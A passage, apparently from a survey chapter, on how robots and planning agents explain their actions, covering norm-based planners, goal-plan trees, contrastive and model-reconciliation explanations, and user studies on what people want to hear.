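To find the best outcome, the planning software needs some memory, because the robot may walk out with the watch only if it paid earlier. The software turns each rule into a small machine that tracks, for each item, whether the robot has satisfied or broken the rule. It combines these machines with a model of the shop, so that every combined state contains both the present situation and the relevant history. It then gives a reward for each item that newly satisfies a rule and a penalty for each new violation, and calculates the best action in every combined state.

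This works only for rules where a finite record of behaviour is enough to tell whether the robot has kept or broken them. A theft, for instance, breaks the second rule as soon as it happens. No finite record is enough for a rule that the robot must keep returning to the same place forever, so Arnold and colleagues exclude such rules. This would exclude an endless patrol like the one in Huntington Park, and its designers would have to rewrite it, for example as a round that the robot must finish by a deadline.

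### Three answers to "why?"

The procedure for answering questions comes from *Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020). When the owner asks why some statement about the robot's behaviour is true, the software checks three possibilities in order.

The statement may be false. If the owner asks why the robot didn't buy anything, it replies that it bought the glasses.

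The alternative may be impossible. If she asks why the robot didn't buy everything, the software finds no sequence of actions that would let it buy both items, so the robot replies that this was impossible. It doesn't mention money, because the method cannot yet work out what makes an alternative impossible. An owner who would have given it more money therefore doesn't learn that this would have helped.

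If the alternative was possible, the software searches for the best sequence of actions in which the statement would have been false. Suppose the owner asks why the robot did not leave with everything. The best way to leave with everything is to pick up both items, buy the watch and walk out with the unpaid glasses, which is one theft instead of two. The robot replies that it could have left with everything but would have broken a more important rule. The owner can then ask how it would have done so, which rule it would have broken and why that would have been worse. The robot answers the last question by saying that leaving with unpaid glasses is worse than leaving without the watch.

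The planner chose the robot's actions by making the same comparison, so this answer gives the real reason, but it covers only one alternative. Arnold and colleagues call such answers accurate but imprecise, and leave it to the owner to ask about others.

Sometimes the best alternative is just as good as what the robot did. In an example from *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019), an owner asks why the robot bought the glasses. The robot replies that it could have avoided buying them without breaking more important rules, and if she asks how, it says it would have bought the watch. It doesn't invent a reason for preferring the glasses, as a human shopper might.

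A tie can also expose a missing rule. Suppose the delivery robot in Pittsburgh had used this method with only two rules, to deliver the meal eventually and never to cross against the signal. If Emily Ackerman had asked why it was standing on the kerb ramp, the software would have found that the robot could wait a few feet further back and still satisfy both rules. The robot would have answered that neither rule gave it a reason to be on the ramp. That answer would not have helped her in the road, but it would have shown Starship's engineers that they needed a rule about keeping ramps clear.

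### Supposing the rules were different

The owner can also ask what the robot would do under different rules. In an exchange from Arnold and colleagues, she tells the robot to suppose it didn't have to leave the shop holding everything. When she asks which rules it would then follow, it names only the rule against leaving with unpaid goods. She asks what it would have done, and it says it would simply have left, without breaking any rules. From this she can tell that the rule about holding everything is the robot's only reason for picking anything up. If she then says "make it so", the robot permanently deletes that rule.

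She can also add a rule. When she tells the robot that it must not leave the store, it accepts the rule. When asked which rules it broke, it now includes leaving the store, although it left before the rule existed. An answer about broken rules can therefore mislead unless the robot also mentions when it received each rule.

### Turning formulas into English

Most listeners cannot use a formula, so the software built by Kasenberg and colleagues puts it into words in steps. For the rule against theft, the software first moves "not" to the front, which turns "always not" into "not eventually". It chooses an action, leaving the store, as the main verb and attaches the other conditions as clauses beginning with "while" and "which". It then drops "eventually", which English speakers usually take for granted. The resulting rule is that the robot must not leave the store while holding anything it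 has not bought.

The method can put only simple rules into words. According to *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (2019), a rule may contain one "always" or "eventually", applied to conditions joined by "and". This form covers "Never stand on a ramp while someone is waiting to use it" but not "Stay back until the wheelchair user has passed", which needs "until". The planner accepts a wider range of formulas than the language software does, so a robot might follow a rule it cannot state.

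Kasenberg and colleagues tested the wording on 89 people recruited online. One group read the robot's answers in this English. A second read the same content with the formulas translated almost symbol by symbol, and a third read vague answers, such as that the alternative would have broken more important rules. People who read the full English answers gave higher ratings for how well they understood what the robot was trying to communicate and how it makes decisions. They also trusted the robot more than the second group did, but the difference in trust between them and the third group was not statistically significant (p = 0.06). The study did not test whether anyone could predict what the robot would do next.

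### Robots that refuse an instruction

The ShopWorld robot lets the person talking to it rewrite its rules, which would be dangerous on a street. *Transparency through Explanations and Justifications in Human-Robot Task-Based Communications* (Scheutz, Thielstrom and Abrams, 2022) describes physical robots, built on the same software architecture, that check each instruction before obeying it. The robot checks whether the speaker has the authority to give the instruction, whether it can carry it out, whether it is obliged or permitted to do so, and whether doing so would violate a norm. If a check fails, the robot refuses and gives the fact or rule responsible.

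In one demonstration, a person asks a robot for a mug. The robot has stored the fact that the mug belongs to Ravenna and a rule that nobody may use another person's belongings without permission. It has no record of Ravenna's permission, so it infers that it must not use the mug. It refuses, explaining that the mug is Ravenna's and that it needs her permission. These reasons are the facts that triggered the rule.

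Another robot, asked to do a squat, says that it doesn't know how. The person teaches it the steps, which include crouching down, and asks again. The robot checks the steps, finds that it has no way to crouch, and this time gives that as the reason it can't squat. A patrol robot with this ability could have told Cogo Guebara that it didn't know how to call the police.

These refusals come before the action and need only a few inferences from stored facts. Searching through alternative futures takes longer, and Scheutz and colleagues point out that people often want a robot to follow an instruction at once. They suggest that a robot short of time either refuse out of caution or say that it has not been able to consider everything.

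### A tree of goals for getting coffee

Winikoff's method is for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents, which store beliefs about the world, desires (their goals) and intentions (the plans they have committed to). Programmers write a library of plans for the agent, each with an event that triggers it, a condition for using it and a list of steps. A step can be an action or another goal, for which the agent must then choose a plan. A goal-plan tree is a diagram that shows how a goal breaks down into subgoals and actions, with the conditions for choosing each branch.

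The example comes from Winikoff, Sidorenko and colleagues, in *Why Bad Coffee?*, where an academic called Jo is visiting another university and wants coffee. He can get free but bad coffee from a kitchen machine that needs a staff card, good coffee from the pod machine in his colleague Ann's office, or very good but expensive coffee from a shop. The tree looks like this, with the conditions in brackets:

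- Get coffee: choose one
  - Kitchen coffee (a staff card is available): do in order
    - Get a staff card: choose one
      - Get own card (Jo has one)
      - Get a colleague's card (a colleague is available)
    - Go to the kitchen
    - Get coffee there
  - Office coffee (Ann is in her office): do in order
    - Go to the office
    - Get a pod
    - Get coffee there
  - Shop coffee (Jo has money): do in order
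    - Go to the shop
    - Pay
    - Get coffee there

Winikoff considers a day when Ann is out, and Jo has money and could use either his own card or a colleague's. Jo gets his own card, goes to the kitchen and gets coffee there. Someone asks, "Why did you get your own card?"

The program looks for three kinds of factor. The first is desires, meaning the goals above the action in the tree. The program leaves out any goal that offers a choice, because the option Jo took is more informative. "I want kitchen coffee" already implies "I want coffee". This leaves one desire, for kitchen coffee.

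The program then adds beliefs to the answer. Some of these made the action possible: Jo has his own card, and a staff card is available. The program also includes any condition that ruled out another option, in this case that Ann is not in her office.

The last kind is valuings, the psychologist Bertram Malle's term for what people like or dislike about an action or its result. If Jo did not take an available option, the program infers that he preferred the one he took. Here it infers that he preferred his own card to a colleague's and kitchen coffee to shop coffee, which brings the total to six factors.

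Inferring preferences in this way is risky. Some BDI systems take the first suitable plan in the file, so "I preferred kitchen coffee" would misrepresent a choice that depended only on the order of the plans. Winikoff's method avoids this if the designer marks the choice as ordered, because the program then reports no preference. *Why Bad Coffee?* bases preferences on the quality, cost and distance of each option, so the agent can say that the shop has the best coffee and that quality matters most.

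The method in *Why Bad Coffee?* also produces two kinds of factor that Winikoff's 2026 definition leaves out. One is what an action prepares for, as in "I needed to pay in order to get coffee". The other is a failed attempt, for example when Jo goes to Ann's office, finds that Ann has just left for a meeting, and goes to the shop instead. These could help someone watching a robot understand what its current action is for, and why it made a change of direction that might otherwise look like a fault.

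### From six factors to two

Now suppose someone asks Jo why he got his own card instead of a colleague's. Using a colleague's card is the foil. Both actions serve the goal of getting a staff card, which is where the tree branches into the two. Winikoff reasons that the questioner accepts everything above that goal, so the program removes the factors above it from its explanation.

| Factor | Where it comes from | Kept? |
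|---|---|---|
| Jo wants kitchen coffee | A goal above both cards | No |
| A staff card is available | The condition for kitchen coffee | No |
| Ann is not in her office | The choice between coffees | No |
| Jo prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee | The choice between coffees | No |
| Jo has his own card | The condition for using it | Yes |
| Jo prefers his own card to a colleague's | The choice between cards | Yes |

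In plain English, the answer is "I have my own card, and I would rather use it than a colleague's."

How many factors the program can remove from its answer depends on where the two actions branch apart in the tree. If someone asked why Jo got his own card instead of going to the shop, the actions would branch apart at the top, and by Winikoff's rules all six factors would remain, including Ann's absence, which has nothing to do with the shop.

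Often the questioner doesn't mention a foil. The program then uses as foils all the other actions that Jo could have begun with at any of the choices above, and keeps a factor if it is relevant to at least one of them. For Jo's card, these foils include going to the shop, so the answer again contains all six factors, and the questioner gets the short answer only if she says what she expected.

To measure more generally how much shorter contrastive answers are, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees. Each had at least 20 nodes and up to five levels, with two to five branches below each goal. He based these figures on an existing tree for a robot that makes pancakes. For every action in every tree, the program computed the full answer and a contrastive answer for each possible foil, and counted the factors in each. Once the full answer exceeded ten factors, the median length of the contrastive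 answers stayed roughly constant, so the difference grew as full answers got longer. Contrastive answers were also much shorter than full ones for two trees from a programming competition, one for an elevator controller and one for a logistics system.

A filter can only shorten an answer, so the interesting result is how much the filter removed. The test used random trees whose conditions had no meaning, so it could not show whether the remaining factors were the ones a listener needed.

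#### When the listener had a different foil in mind

One of Winikoff's examples shows how the filter can remove a fact the listener needs. A robot cooking a pancake flips it with a spatula when the first side is ready. The program used tossing the pancake in the air as the foil, so its contrastive answer was "because I have a spatula". This answer omits that the first side was ready, which is what someone would need to hear if they wondered why the robot flipped the pancake then instead of waiting. This was one of the cases where participants in Winikoff's study preferred the full answer. He recommends letting the user name the foil.

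Jo's short answer also leaves out the goal, because both cards serve the same one and the program assumes that the questioner knows it. This is reasonable for an owner who has just asked for kitchen coffee. But a bystander who asks a delivery robot why it is waiting on this side of the street instead of the other may not know that it is delivering anything, and a contrastive answer would not tell them. The program should probably include the goal in answers to people who are meeting a robot for the first time.

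### Answers from a record of what happened

A goal-plan tree has one place for each action and does not record time, so it cannot distinguish the third time a robot did something from the first. Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, in *AgentSpeaX*, attach a time to each factor and derive the factors from a record of what the agent did. In their example, a cleaning robot moves from place to place, picks up any rubbish and carries it to a disposal point. When asked why the robot picked up rubbish at step 2, the program reports that the robot believed there was no rubbish at its location at step 1 and that there was some at step 2. It also reports the goals the robot was pursuing at each step.

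The program can report a preference only if the record includes one, so it does not present an accident of ordering as a preference. The robot's answers are not yet conversational. For example, the desires it lists include "checkslot_rec", a label its programmers gave to a plan. Winikoff and colleagues translated the robot's record into the explanation program's format by hand for this example, although they say software could extract the same information.

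Another method searches the record for the moment when the foil became impossible. Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan*, use a household robot whose owner asks for beer. The robot goes to the fridge and then places an order for more beer, and the owner asks why it did this instead of getting one from the fridge. The program finds the plan that produced the order. It then looks for plans that include getting a beer from the fridge and picks the one whose conditions are most similar to those of the plan the robot used. Next it lists the conditions that the foil plan needed and the actual plan did not:

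Δ = Pre(foil plan) \ Pre(actual plan)

Pre stands for a plan's trigger and conditions, and the backslash means "leaving out those in". The important condition here is that there is beer in the fridge. Finally, the program searches backwards through the record for the last event that made this condition false. It finds the moment when the robot, standing at the fridge, dropped its belief that there was beer inside.

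Davies and Esfandiari compare this with Winikoff's method, which would answer only that there was no beer in the fridge. Their answer also includes the event, so the owner can check whether the robot was right at that moment, perhaps because she remembers a bottle behind the milk. However, their method requires her to name a foil. When the robot could have used either plan, the program can explain the choice only if the record includes the reason for it.

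### Deciding which actions need an explanation

All these methods require a person to ask first, which is little help to someone with only a second to react. *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots* (Wang, Calandra and Klös, 2025) describes a kitchen robot that decides for itself when to explain. A user asks it to load the used cups from the table into the dishwasher. She expects it to go to the table, which is closer, but it goes to the dishwasher first because it needs to open the door before its hands are full.

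Wang and colleagues first surveyed 33 people from academic institutions about scenes like this. The more an action surprised the participants, the more likely they were to want an explanation. Each extra point on a five-point scale of surprise multiplied the odds that they wanted one by about 3.3.

To predict what will surprise the user, the robot keeps a list, for each action, of what the user expects it to do next. If the next action in its plan is not on the list, the robot explains it before carrying it out, and then adds it to the list. A robot that starts with empty lists explains everything once. Designers can avoid this by filling in obvious pairs, such as opening a door and then going through it. The robot can also keep separate lists for different people, since actions that the user expects may surprise someone who did not hear the request.

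A second procedure composes the explanation. It collects the conditions that led the robot to adopt its current plan and the larger plans that one belongs to, then looks ahead for the first action that will change one of these conditions. In the dishwasher example, the door is closed, and opening it will change that. The robot can therefore give the user both a cause and the next step of the plan by saying that it is going to the dishwasher to open it because the door is closed.

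The lists are a crude model of what a person expects, because they ignore the circumstances. Once a robot has explained why it stopped after driving forward, it will treat stopping as expected from then on, even if it next stops in front of a wheelchair. The lists could also help with contrastive questions. When a user asks "why?" without naming a foil, the actions listed as expected are good candidates for it. Wang and colleagues have built a prototype in simulation but have not yet tested the method on a physical robot.

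### What the methods take for granted

The temporal-logic method assumes that every action has one certain result and that the robot knows the complete state of the world and how the world works. It needs these assumptions because it compares whole futures. If another customer might buy the watch first, a plan to buy it has several possible outcomes, and the robot would have to compare their probabilities and then explain the comparison to its owner. Arnold and colleagues regard this as an open problem.

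Comparing whole futures also takes a lot of computation. If each item in a shop can be on the shelf, held by the robot but not paid for, or held and paid for, two items have 9 possible combinations of states and twenty have about 3.5 billion. On a poster about their work, Kasenberg and colleagues call the planner impractical for anything but trivial settings.

The tree-based methods avoid most of this computation because they report only what the agent believed and chose. In *Why Bad Coffee?*, the time needed to compute an explanation grows only in proportion to the size of the tree. The answer can be faithful even when the agent's beliefs are false. If Jo says that Ann is not in her office, and his listener has just seen her there, the listener can correct him. These methods cannot work out what would have happened if Jo had gone to the office anyway, which the temporal-logic method could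 do in a world simple enough for it.

Questions have to take a form that the software recognises. The ShopWorld robot can parse only certain sentence patterns, and Arnold and colleagues admit that it would cope badly with people who had not been told about them. Users must give Ex-Plan the foil in the program's vocabulary. A stranger on a pavement is unlikely to know either the patterns or the vocabulary, so a robot there would need additional software to interpret what she says. If that software misinterpreted her, the robot could give a faithful answer to a question she did not ask.

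Both approaches also depend on people to write the goals. Somebody has to think of the rule about ramps, or put "borrow a colleague's card" into the tree, before the robot can mention it. The explanation can't be more detailed than the named actions. "Go to the kitchen" is a single step in Jo's tree, however many turns and stops the journey involves. If the delivery robot in West Hollywood had used a tree in which driving to the customer was a single action, it could have explained why it was on that pavement but not why it had swerved in front of Mark Chaney.

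## Choosing what to say, to whom and when

A robot that can trace every reason for an action still has to leave most of them out when it explains itself. Jo had six reasons for fetching his staff card, and a delivery robot crossing a city would have far more. A contrastive question shortens the answer, but only if the listener names the action she expected. A robot that speaks first has no question to work from, so its designers need another way to decide which facts to include, which to say first and when to keep quiet.

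### What people rate highly

Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, whose definitions of purposive and mechanistic explanations appear above, also tested which explanations people like. They made 14 animated clips of traffic seen from above, each 5 to 15 seconds long, with one car in blue. In one clip, the blue car slows for a right turn because a building blocks its view, then stops for two pedestrians. In another, it brakes sharply when a ball rolls into the road, and a child comes out from behind a truck.

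In the first part of the experiment, 54 people each watched seven clips. They knew where the blue car was heading, and wrote four short texts about each clip in response to four prompts:

- The descriptive prompt asked what the car did.
- The purposive prompt asked why it "took these actions over different actions to reach its goal".
- The mechanistic prompt asked how the scenario had influenced it.
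- The counterfactual prompt asked for changes to the scenario that would make the car act differently.

In the second part, 382 other people each watched one clip, without learning the car's destination, and rated 13 explanations of it. Gyevnar and colleagues left out the plain descriptions. The raters judged on five-point scales whether each explanation was satisfying, complete and detailed enough, and the average of these three ratings was the measure of quality. The raters also scored how much each explanation dealt with the car's goals, desires or intentions, with other road users, and with the road layout or traffic laws.

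Raters scored explanations written for the purposive and mechanistic prompts slightly higher than counterfactual ones, by almost the same amount (regression coefficients of 0.09 and 0.10), so asking people for a purpose produced no better explanations than asking them for a cause. Raters gave higher quality ratings to explanations that seemed to deal more with the car's goals. This perceived focus on goals predicted quality better than the prompt or any other feature in the analysis. It also best predicted whether raters thought the explanation helped them judge when to trust the car.

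Of the explanations that people rated, 73% contained at least two forms, and 38% of the plain descriptions included purposive wording although the prompt had not asked for it. Scores varied widely within a single form. For the clip with the pedestrians, one answer to the purposive prompt cited traffic laws and the pedestrians' safety and scored 4.8 out of 5, while another, "It just followed the directions", scored 2.06. A mechanistic answer about the pedestrians and the sharpness of the turn scored 4.78.

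Half of the writers read throughout that the blue vehicle was a "self-driving car", and the other half read only "car". The wording made no detectable difference to the quality of their explanations or to how much purpose raters saw in them. People apparently attribute goals to an autonomous car as readily as to a human driver. However, the raters' questions all referred to a self-driving car, so the experiment can't show whether listeners would judge the same explanation differently if they thought a person had been driving.

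Counterfactuals may have scored low partly because of the prompt. Writers were asked how the scene could change, but raters judged their answers as explanations of why the car behaved as it did. Gyevnar and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people preferred counterfactuals. In one, by Celar and Byrne, an algorithm decided whether somebody had drunk too much to drive. People were more satisfied reading how many drinks would have kept the person under the limit than how many had put them over it. People have little reason to think about the goals of an algorithm with one simple rule.

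The main result is also less certain because the same person rated both the purpose and the quality of an explanation, and somebody who liked it may have been generous on both scales. The ratings don't measure faithfulness. The cars were animations, and the writers inferred the cars' reasons from a few seconds of video, so a driver's motive that a writer made up could score as well as one that a real car's software had used. Nobody had to predict what the car would do next, though pedestrians need explanations that help them do so.

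### Goals, beliefs and what the listener already knows

A robot can explain its actions by citing a goal or a belief. *The Role of Perception, Acceptance, and Cognition in the Usefulness of Robot Explanations* (Kopecka, Such and Luck, 2024) compares the two in an online survey of 468 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant read descriptions of 28 actions by a household robot, each with one explanation, and rated the explanation's usefulness from 1 to 7. Seven of the explanations cited a goal, seven cited a belief, seven cited both, and seven only restated the action. For example, the belief explanation for preparing a meal was that it was almost a usual mealtime.

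Adding up the seven ratings of each type gives a score between 7 and 49.

| What the explanation contained | Median score |
|---|---|
| Goal and belief | 42 |
| Belief only | 38 |
| Goal only | 36 |
| The action again | 20 |

The difference between goals and beliefs was not statistically significant. When Kopecka and colleagues subtracted each person's score for the restated actions from that person's other scores, beliefs scored significantly higher than goals. But subtracting the same number from two scores can't change which is higher, so this is weak evidence that people prefer beliefs. The advantage of giving both is much clearer, and doing so takes only a few extra words.

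A result from Wang and colleagues seems to contradict the preference for purpose. Their 33 participants rated explanations of surprising actions by a kitchen robot on a five-point scale. Explanations that gave only the robot's high-level goal averaged 1.59, hardly better than restating the action (1.53). Those that gave the key circumstances behind the action averaged 4.38. Longer lists of everything the robot believed or intended did less well, at 3.88 and 3.34.

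This is probably because the person in the kitchen already knew the goal. She had asked the robot to load the dishwasher and only needed to know why it went there before collecting the cups. The people who rated the traffic clips did not know where the blue car was going. A passer-by who meets a delivery robot does not know its goal either, so that may be the most useful thing the robot can tell her.

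### Saying the most informative step first

If the value of a statement depends on what the listener already believes, a robot can estimate those beliefs and calculate which statement would change them most. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (Persiani and Hellström, 2025) describes a way to do this. The robot keeps one model of its own goal, beliefs and plan, and another of what the listener thinks these might be. The second model assigns a probability to each possible combination of goal, beliefs and plan.

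Let p be the probability that the listener gives to the robot's real goal and plan. The distance between the two models is then

H = −log₂ p

This is zero when the listener is certain of the truth, and it grows as the truth seems less likely to her. (With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit.) The information gain of a statement o is the amount by which it reduces this distance:

IG(o) = log₂ p(after o) − log₂ p(before o)

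Suppose a hospital robot is on its way to a ward upstairs. A nurse who meets it in the corridor thinks there is a 50% chance that it is going to the pharmacy, a 30% chance that it is going to the laboratory and a 20% chance that it is going to the ward. Each journey has three steps. The robot drives to the end of the corridor, then turns left for the pharmacy or takes the lift for the other two destinations, and finally makes its delivery. The nurse knows these routes and thinks the robot is equally likely to mention any step of its plan.

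| What the robot says | Pharmacy | Laboratory | Ward | H (bits) | Gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.32 | 0 |
| "I will drive to the end of the corridor" | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.32 | 0 |
| "I will take the lift" | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.32 | 1 |
| "I will deliver this to the ward" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.32 |

The nurse learns nothing from hearing the first step of the plan, because the robot would take it whichever plan it had. Hearing about the lift rules out the pharmacy and raises the ward's probability to 0.2 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.4. Hearing about the delivery leaves only the real plan, so the robot should mention the delivery first, although it comes last in the plan. The method never selects a step that is not in the plan, because mentioning one would reduce the probability of the real plan to zero and make the gain minus infinity.

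Persiani and Hellström first tried the method on standard planning problems, including parcel logistics and satellite control. It tended to begin with the steps that directly achieve the goal. Because these usually come late in a plan, telling the plan backwards was about as informative as the method for the first tenth of the steps. Telling it forwards, as most earlier systems did, was the least informative.

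They then tested it on ten people in a simulated warehouse. In each of 12 scenarios, a participant saw a map of two rooms joined by a corridor, with red or blue shapes in the rooms, three exit doors and a charging station. The robot had to collect two of the objects and leave by one of the doors, and in half the scenarios it also had to recharge. The participant read the robot's plan one sentence at a time, and after each sentence she chose one of three possible goals or answered that she didn't know.

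For one plan, the forward order began "I will navigate to the central corridor." The backward order began with the exit door, and the informative order with "I will grab a red circle." With the informative order, 85% of participants' predictions were correct after they had read 20% of a plan, about two sentences. They needed about half the plan to do as well with the backward order, and almost all of it with the forward order. Both differences were statistically significant (p = 0.04 and p = 0.0014), though ten people is a very small sample. This test measured whether people could work out the robot's goal, which the ratings of the traffic clips did not.

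Unlike most people who meet a robot, the participants had also received a thorough introduction to the task and could see the three candidate goals on the screen. If the robot's model of the listener omits a goal she has in mind, the method may not choose the statement that would rule it out. The search also becomes slow as the number of steps grows, because the program tries every combination. Choosing two steps from nine gives 36 combinations, but choosing five from 35 gives 324,632.

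Persiani and Hellström measure uncertainty about the robot's goal and plan as a whole, but a bystander such as Mark Chaney, on his mobility scooter, may care only about the robot's next move. A designer could keep the same calculation but define p as the probability the listener gives to the robot's actual path over the next few seconds. The most informative statement would then often be one about the robot's next step.

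### Correcting the belief that makes a plan look wrong

A listener may know the robot's goal and still think its plan is foolish. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) treat this as a difference between the robot's model of the task and the person's. Each model contains the starting situation, the goal, and the conditions, effects and cost of every action. The robot's plan has the lowest possible cost in its own model but not in the person's. The robot explains the plan by correcting the person's model until the plan is also the best one there, a process they call model reconciliation.

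Their example is Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm. Before it drives anywhere, Fetch has to tuck in its arm and lower its torso, or it may topple over. Its plan for moving a block is to pick up the block, tuck its arm, drive and put the block down. Someone who doesn't know about the danger would leave out the tucking. Her model differs from the robot's in three ways:

- She doesn't know that Fetch must tuck its arm before driving.
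- She doesn't know that it must lower its torso before driving.
- She doesn't know that tucking the arm also lowers the torso.

The robot needs to tell her only the first of these. Once she knows it, the shortest plan in her model is the robot's own plan, although she is still wrong about the torso. Chakraborti and colleagues call this a minimally complete explanation. If π* is the robot's plan and M̂ is the person's model after the explanation, the explanation is complete when

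C(π*, M̂) = C*(M̂)

where C is the cost of the plan in that model and C* is the cost of the cheapest plan. A minimally complete explanation is the smallest set of corrections that achieves this. The program finds it by searching through versions of the person's model, starting with her present one and changing one fact at a time.

Such a short explanation can stop working when she learns more. Suppose somebody later tells her, correctly, that Fetch must also lower its torso before driving. She still doesn't know that tucking the arm does this, so the robot's plan again seems wrong to her, this time because it seems to lack a step. The robot can prevent this by mentioning from the start that tucking the arm lowers the torso. Chakraborti and colleagues call an explanation monotonic if no further correction can undo it. Monotonic explanations are longer, but they suit an owner who will keep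 learning about her robot better than they suit a stranger who will see it once.

#### Tests with people

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation – An Empirical Study* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2018) tested the idea in a simulated search-and-rescue mission. A robot is inside a damaged building where rubble blocks some paths. Its human commander is outside, with a map from before the disaster.

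In the first study, volunteers played the robot and explained 12 plans by marking corrections on a teammate's map. Most of the 12 people who weren't told to be brief marked every difference between the maps. Another ten had to use as little information as possible, and mostly gave minimally complete explanations. People can evidently give such explanations, but seem to do so only when they have a reason to be brief. Many in the first group also added written comments, and they were more sure that map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient.

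In the second study, 27 people acted as the commander and judged whether each of the robot's plans was the best available or just workable. They earned 50 points for a correct answer, lost 20 for a wrong one, and lost 5 for asking for an explanation. Most of those who asked for an explanation then judged the plan correctly. Even when the plan was the best one on their own map, participants asked for an explanation about a third of the time. The empirical study attributes this to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and to the effort of working out the best route. People don't calculate optimal plans in their heads, so a plan can need explaining even when the listener has all the relevant facts.

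A robot can also avoid having to explain itself by accepting a worse plan that matches what people expect. On a measure where lower is better, the robot's best plans in the rescue task averaged 5.5 and needed about 2.5 corrections to the commander's map. Plans that matched the commander's expectations needed no corrections but scored 16, and a compromise scored 8.5 and needed one. The best choice depends on the listener's situation. A robot with a willing listener and a long way to go should probably explain, while one crossing the path of somebody who can't hear it might do better to take the longer route that person expects.

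#### When the robot does not know what the listener believes

The original method assumes that the robot has a complete and correct copy of the person's model. *Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) calls this unrealistic for robots that help people at home, because people don't want to describe everything they believe to a machine. Instead, a large language model receives the user's question and the robot's own records, and predicts where the user and the robot disagree. Besides proving that its plan was the best, the robot can then also correct a mistake about the starting situation, such as where an object is. But the language model can guess wrong about the misunderstanding, and the robot would then correct a belief the user never held.

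Several explanations may be equally short, so brevity alone may not determine which facts to include. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that users valued some of the shortest explanations more than others, although they were equivalent in theory. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) notes that the method treats the listener as perfectly rational, which people are not, though its explanations have proved useful in many tests.

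Model reconciliation helps explain the ratings in the kitchen survey. The owner's model lacked one fact, that the robot can't open the dishwasher with its hands full. The popular explanations supplied facts of this kind, which repeating the goal would not have done.

### Fitting the answer to the person who asks

The people a robot talks to in a shared building may have little knowledge in common. *Personalized causal explanations of a robot's behavior* (Galeas, Bensch and colleagues, 2025) describes a system designed for a robot in a retirement home, where the person asking a question might be a resident, a visiting relative or a technician. The robot keeps a log of its actions and the conditions that led to each one. When someone asks a question, a program identifies the action they mean and their probable role from the wording. The robot then finds the latest matching log entry and turns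 the recorded causes into a plain but clumsy text, which a language model shortens for someone in that role.

When a relative asks why her father Alberto had cognitive therapy that day, the log contains three causes: the robot's camera detected Alberto, he had a session on his schedule, and it was therapy time. The final answer is that the robot recognised her father, had a record of his session and offered him the activity on its screen. It leaves out the camera, a detail that might interest a technician.

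Galeas and colleagues tested four inputs to the language model: the facts from the log alone, the facts with the question, the facts with the role, and all three. Thirty people compared the results and most often preferred the version that used all three, followed by the facts with the role. The judges were mostly staff in a university electronics department who were assessing what would suit residents and relatives, and those groups might choose differently.

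The program recognised the asker's role in 83% to 90% of cases, depending on the role. A mistake could just make the answer too technical. A more serious risk is that a robot might describe a resident's therapy to a stranger who says "my father", because it takes those words as proof of kinship. A robot can reasonably guess from someone's wording how much detail they would like, but it needs better evidence to decide what they are entitled to know.

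It is less clear that robots should adapt to personality. In the survey by Kopecka and colleagues, people with a more positive attitude to the robot rated every type of explanation higher, even those that only repeated the action. Since this pattern mostly reflects their goodwill, it gives little guidance on what the robot should tell them. The robot's appearance may also affect what people expect to hear. *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) reports that the more human a robot looked, the less often participants mentioned a user's instructions when explaining what it did, and suggests that people may see machine-like robots as tools that carry out orders. If so, a humanoid robot might have to tell its owner "because you asked me to", while the owner of a more machine-like robot would already assume it.

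### When people want an explanation

Even a well-chosen explanation is a nuisance if nobody needs it. In *When Do People Want an Explanation from a Robot?*, Wachowiak, Fenn and colleagues (2024) showed 186 people 16 videos of robots and asked whether and how the robot should communicate afterwards. The videos covered seven kinds of situation: the robot succeeded at a task, made an error, was unable to do what somebody asked, acted inefficiently, broke a social norm, was uncertain or met unforeseen circumstances. According to the study's dataset, *HRI Video Survey on Preferred Robot Responses*, the norm violations concerned conversation and physical distance, and the inabilities included an object too high to grasp and a broken wrist.

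Participants rated several possible responses, including an apology, a request for help and an explanation of why the robot had acted as it did. The explanation was one of the two highest-rated responses in every kind of situation except ordinary success. The other responses were useful in far fewer situations. This fits the kitchen survey, in which surprise made people want explanations, but explanations also rated highly in cases that a test for surprising actions might miss. For example, a robot that cannot decide between two locations may not have done anything surprising yet.

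Wachowiak and colleagues found no significant correlation between the responses people preferred and traits such as their general attitude to robots. Designers can therefore start with the situation and consider the listener's personality later, if at all.

Gestures alone may not be enough to explain why a robot can't do a task. In *The Need for Verbal Robot Explanations*, Han, Phillips and Yanco showed 366 people a video of a robot told to hand over a cup slightly out of its reach. In one version the robot did nothing. In others it tried to show the problem through movement, for example by turning its head towards the cup. Such a look can show what the robot is attending to, but not that the cup is too far away. Participants wanted an explanation whichever version they saw. They preferred to hear a short summary at the time, with room for a few follow-up questions.

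These participants judged a robot that had already failed or broken a norm. *Reactive or Proactive?* (LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues, 2024) examines whether a robot should speak sooner, comparing a system that explains a failure after it happens with one that checks the assumptions behind its next steps and explains a likely problem in advance. Participants found the advance explanations more understandable and better timed. An early warning also gives a person the chance to help, for example by moving a cup closer before the robot reaches for it.

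A robot on a pavement may not have time to explain itself before it meets someone. If a robot and a pedestrian are nine metres apart and moving towards each other at 1.5 metres per second each, they will meet in three seconds. At a normal speaking rate of about 150 words a minute, the robot can say seven words in that time, or five if the pedestrian needs the last second to react. "I will navigate to the central corridor" is seven words long, so it would leave her no time to react. "Stopping here, please pass" is four, which gives her time to step aside. The robot can explain why it stopped once she has passed, if she wants to know.

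The robot must also choose what to say in time. In slow surroundings, it can compare many statements and pick the best. On the street, it would need short messages ready for events its designers can foresee, such as stopping, reversing or giving way. It could then use its computing time to decide which message is true.

### The case for saying nothing

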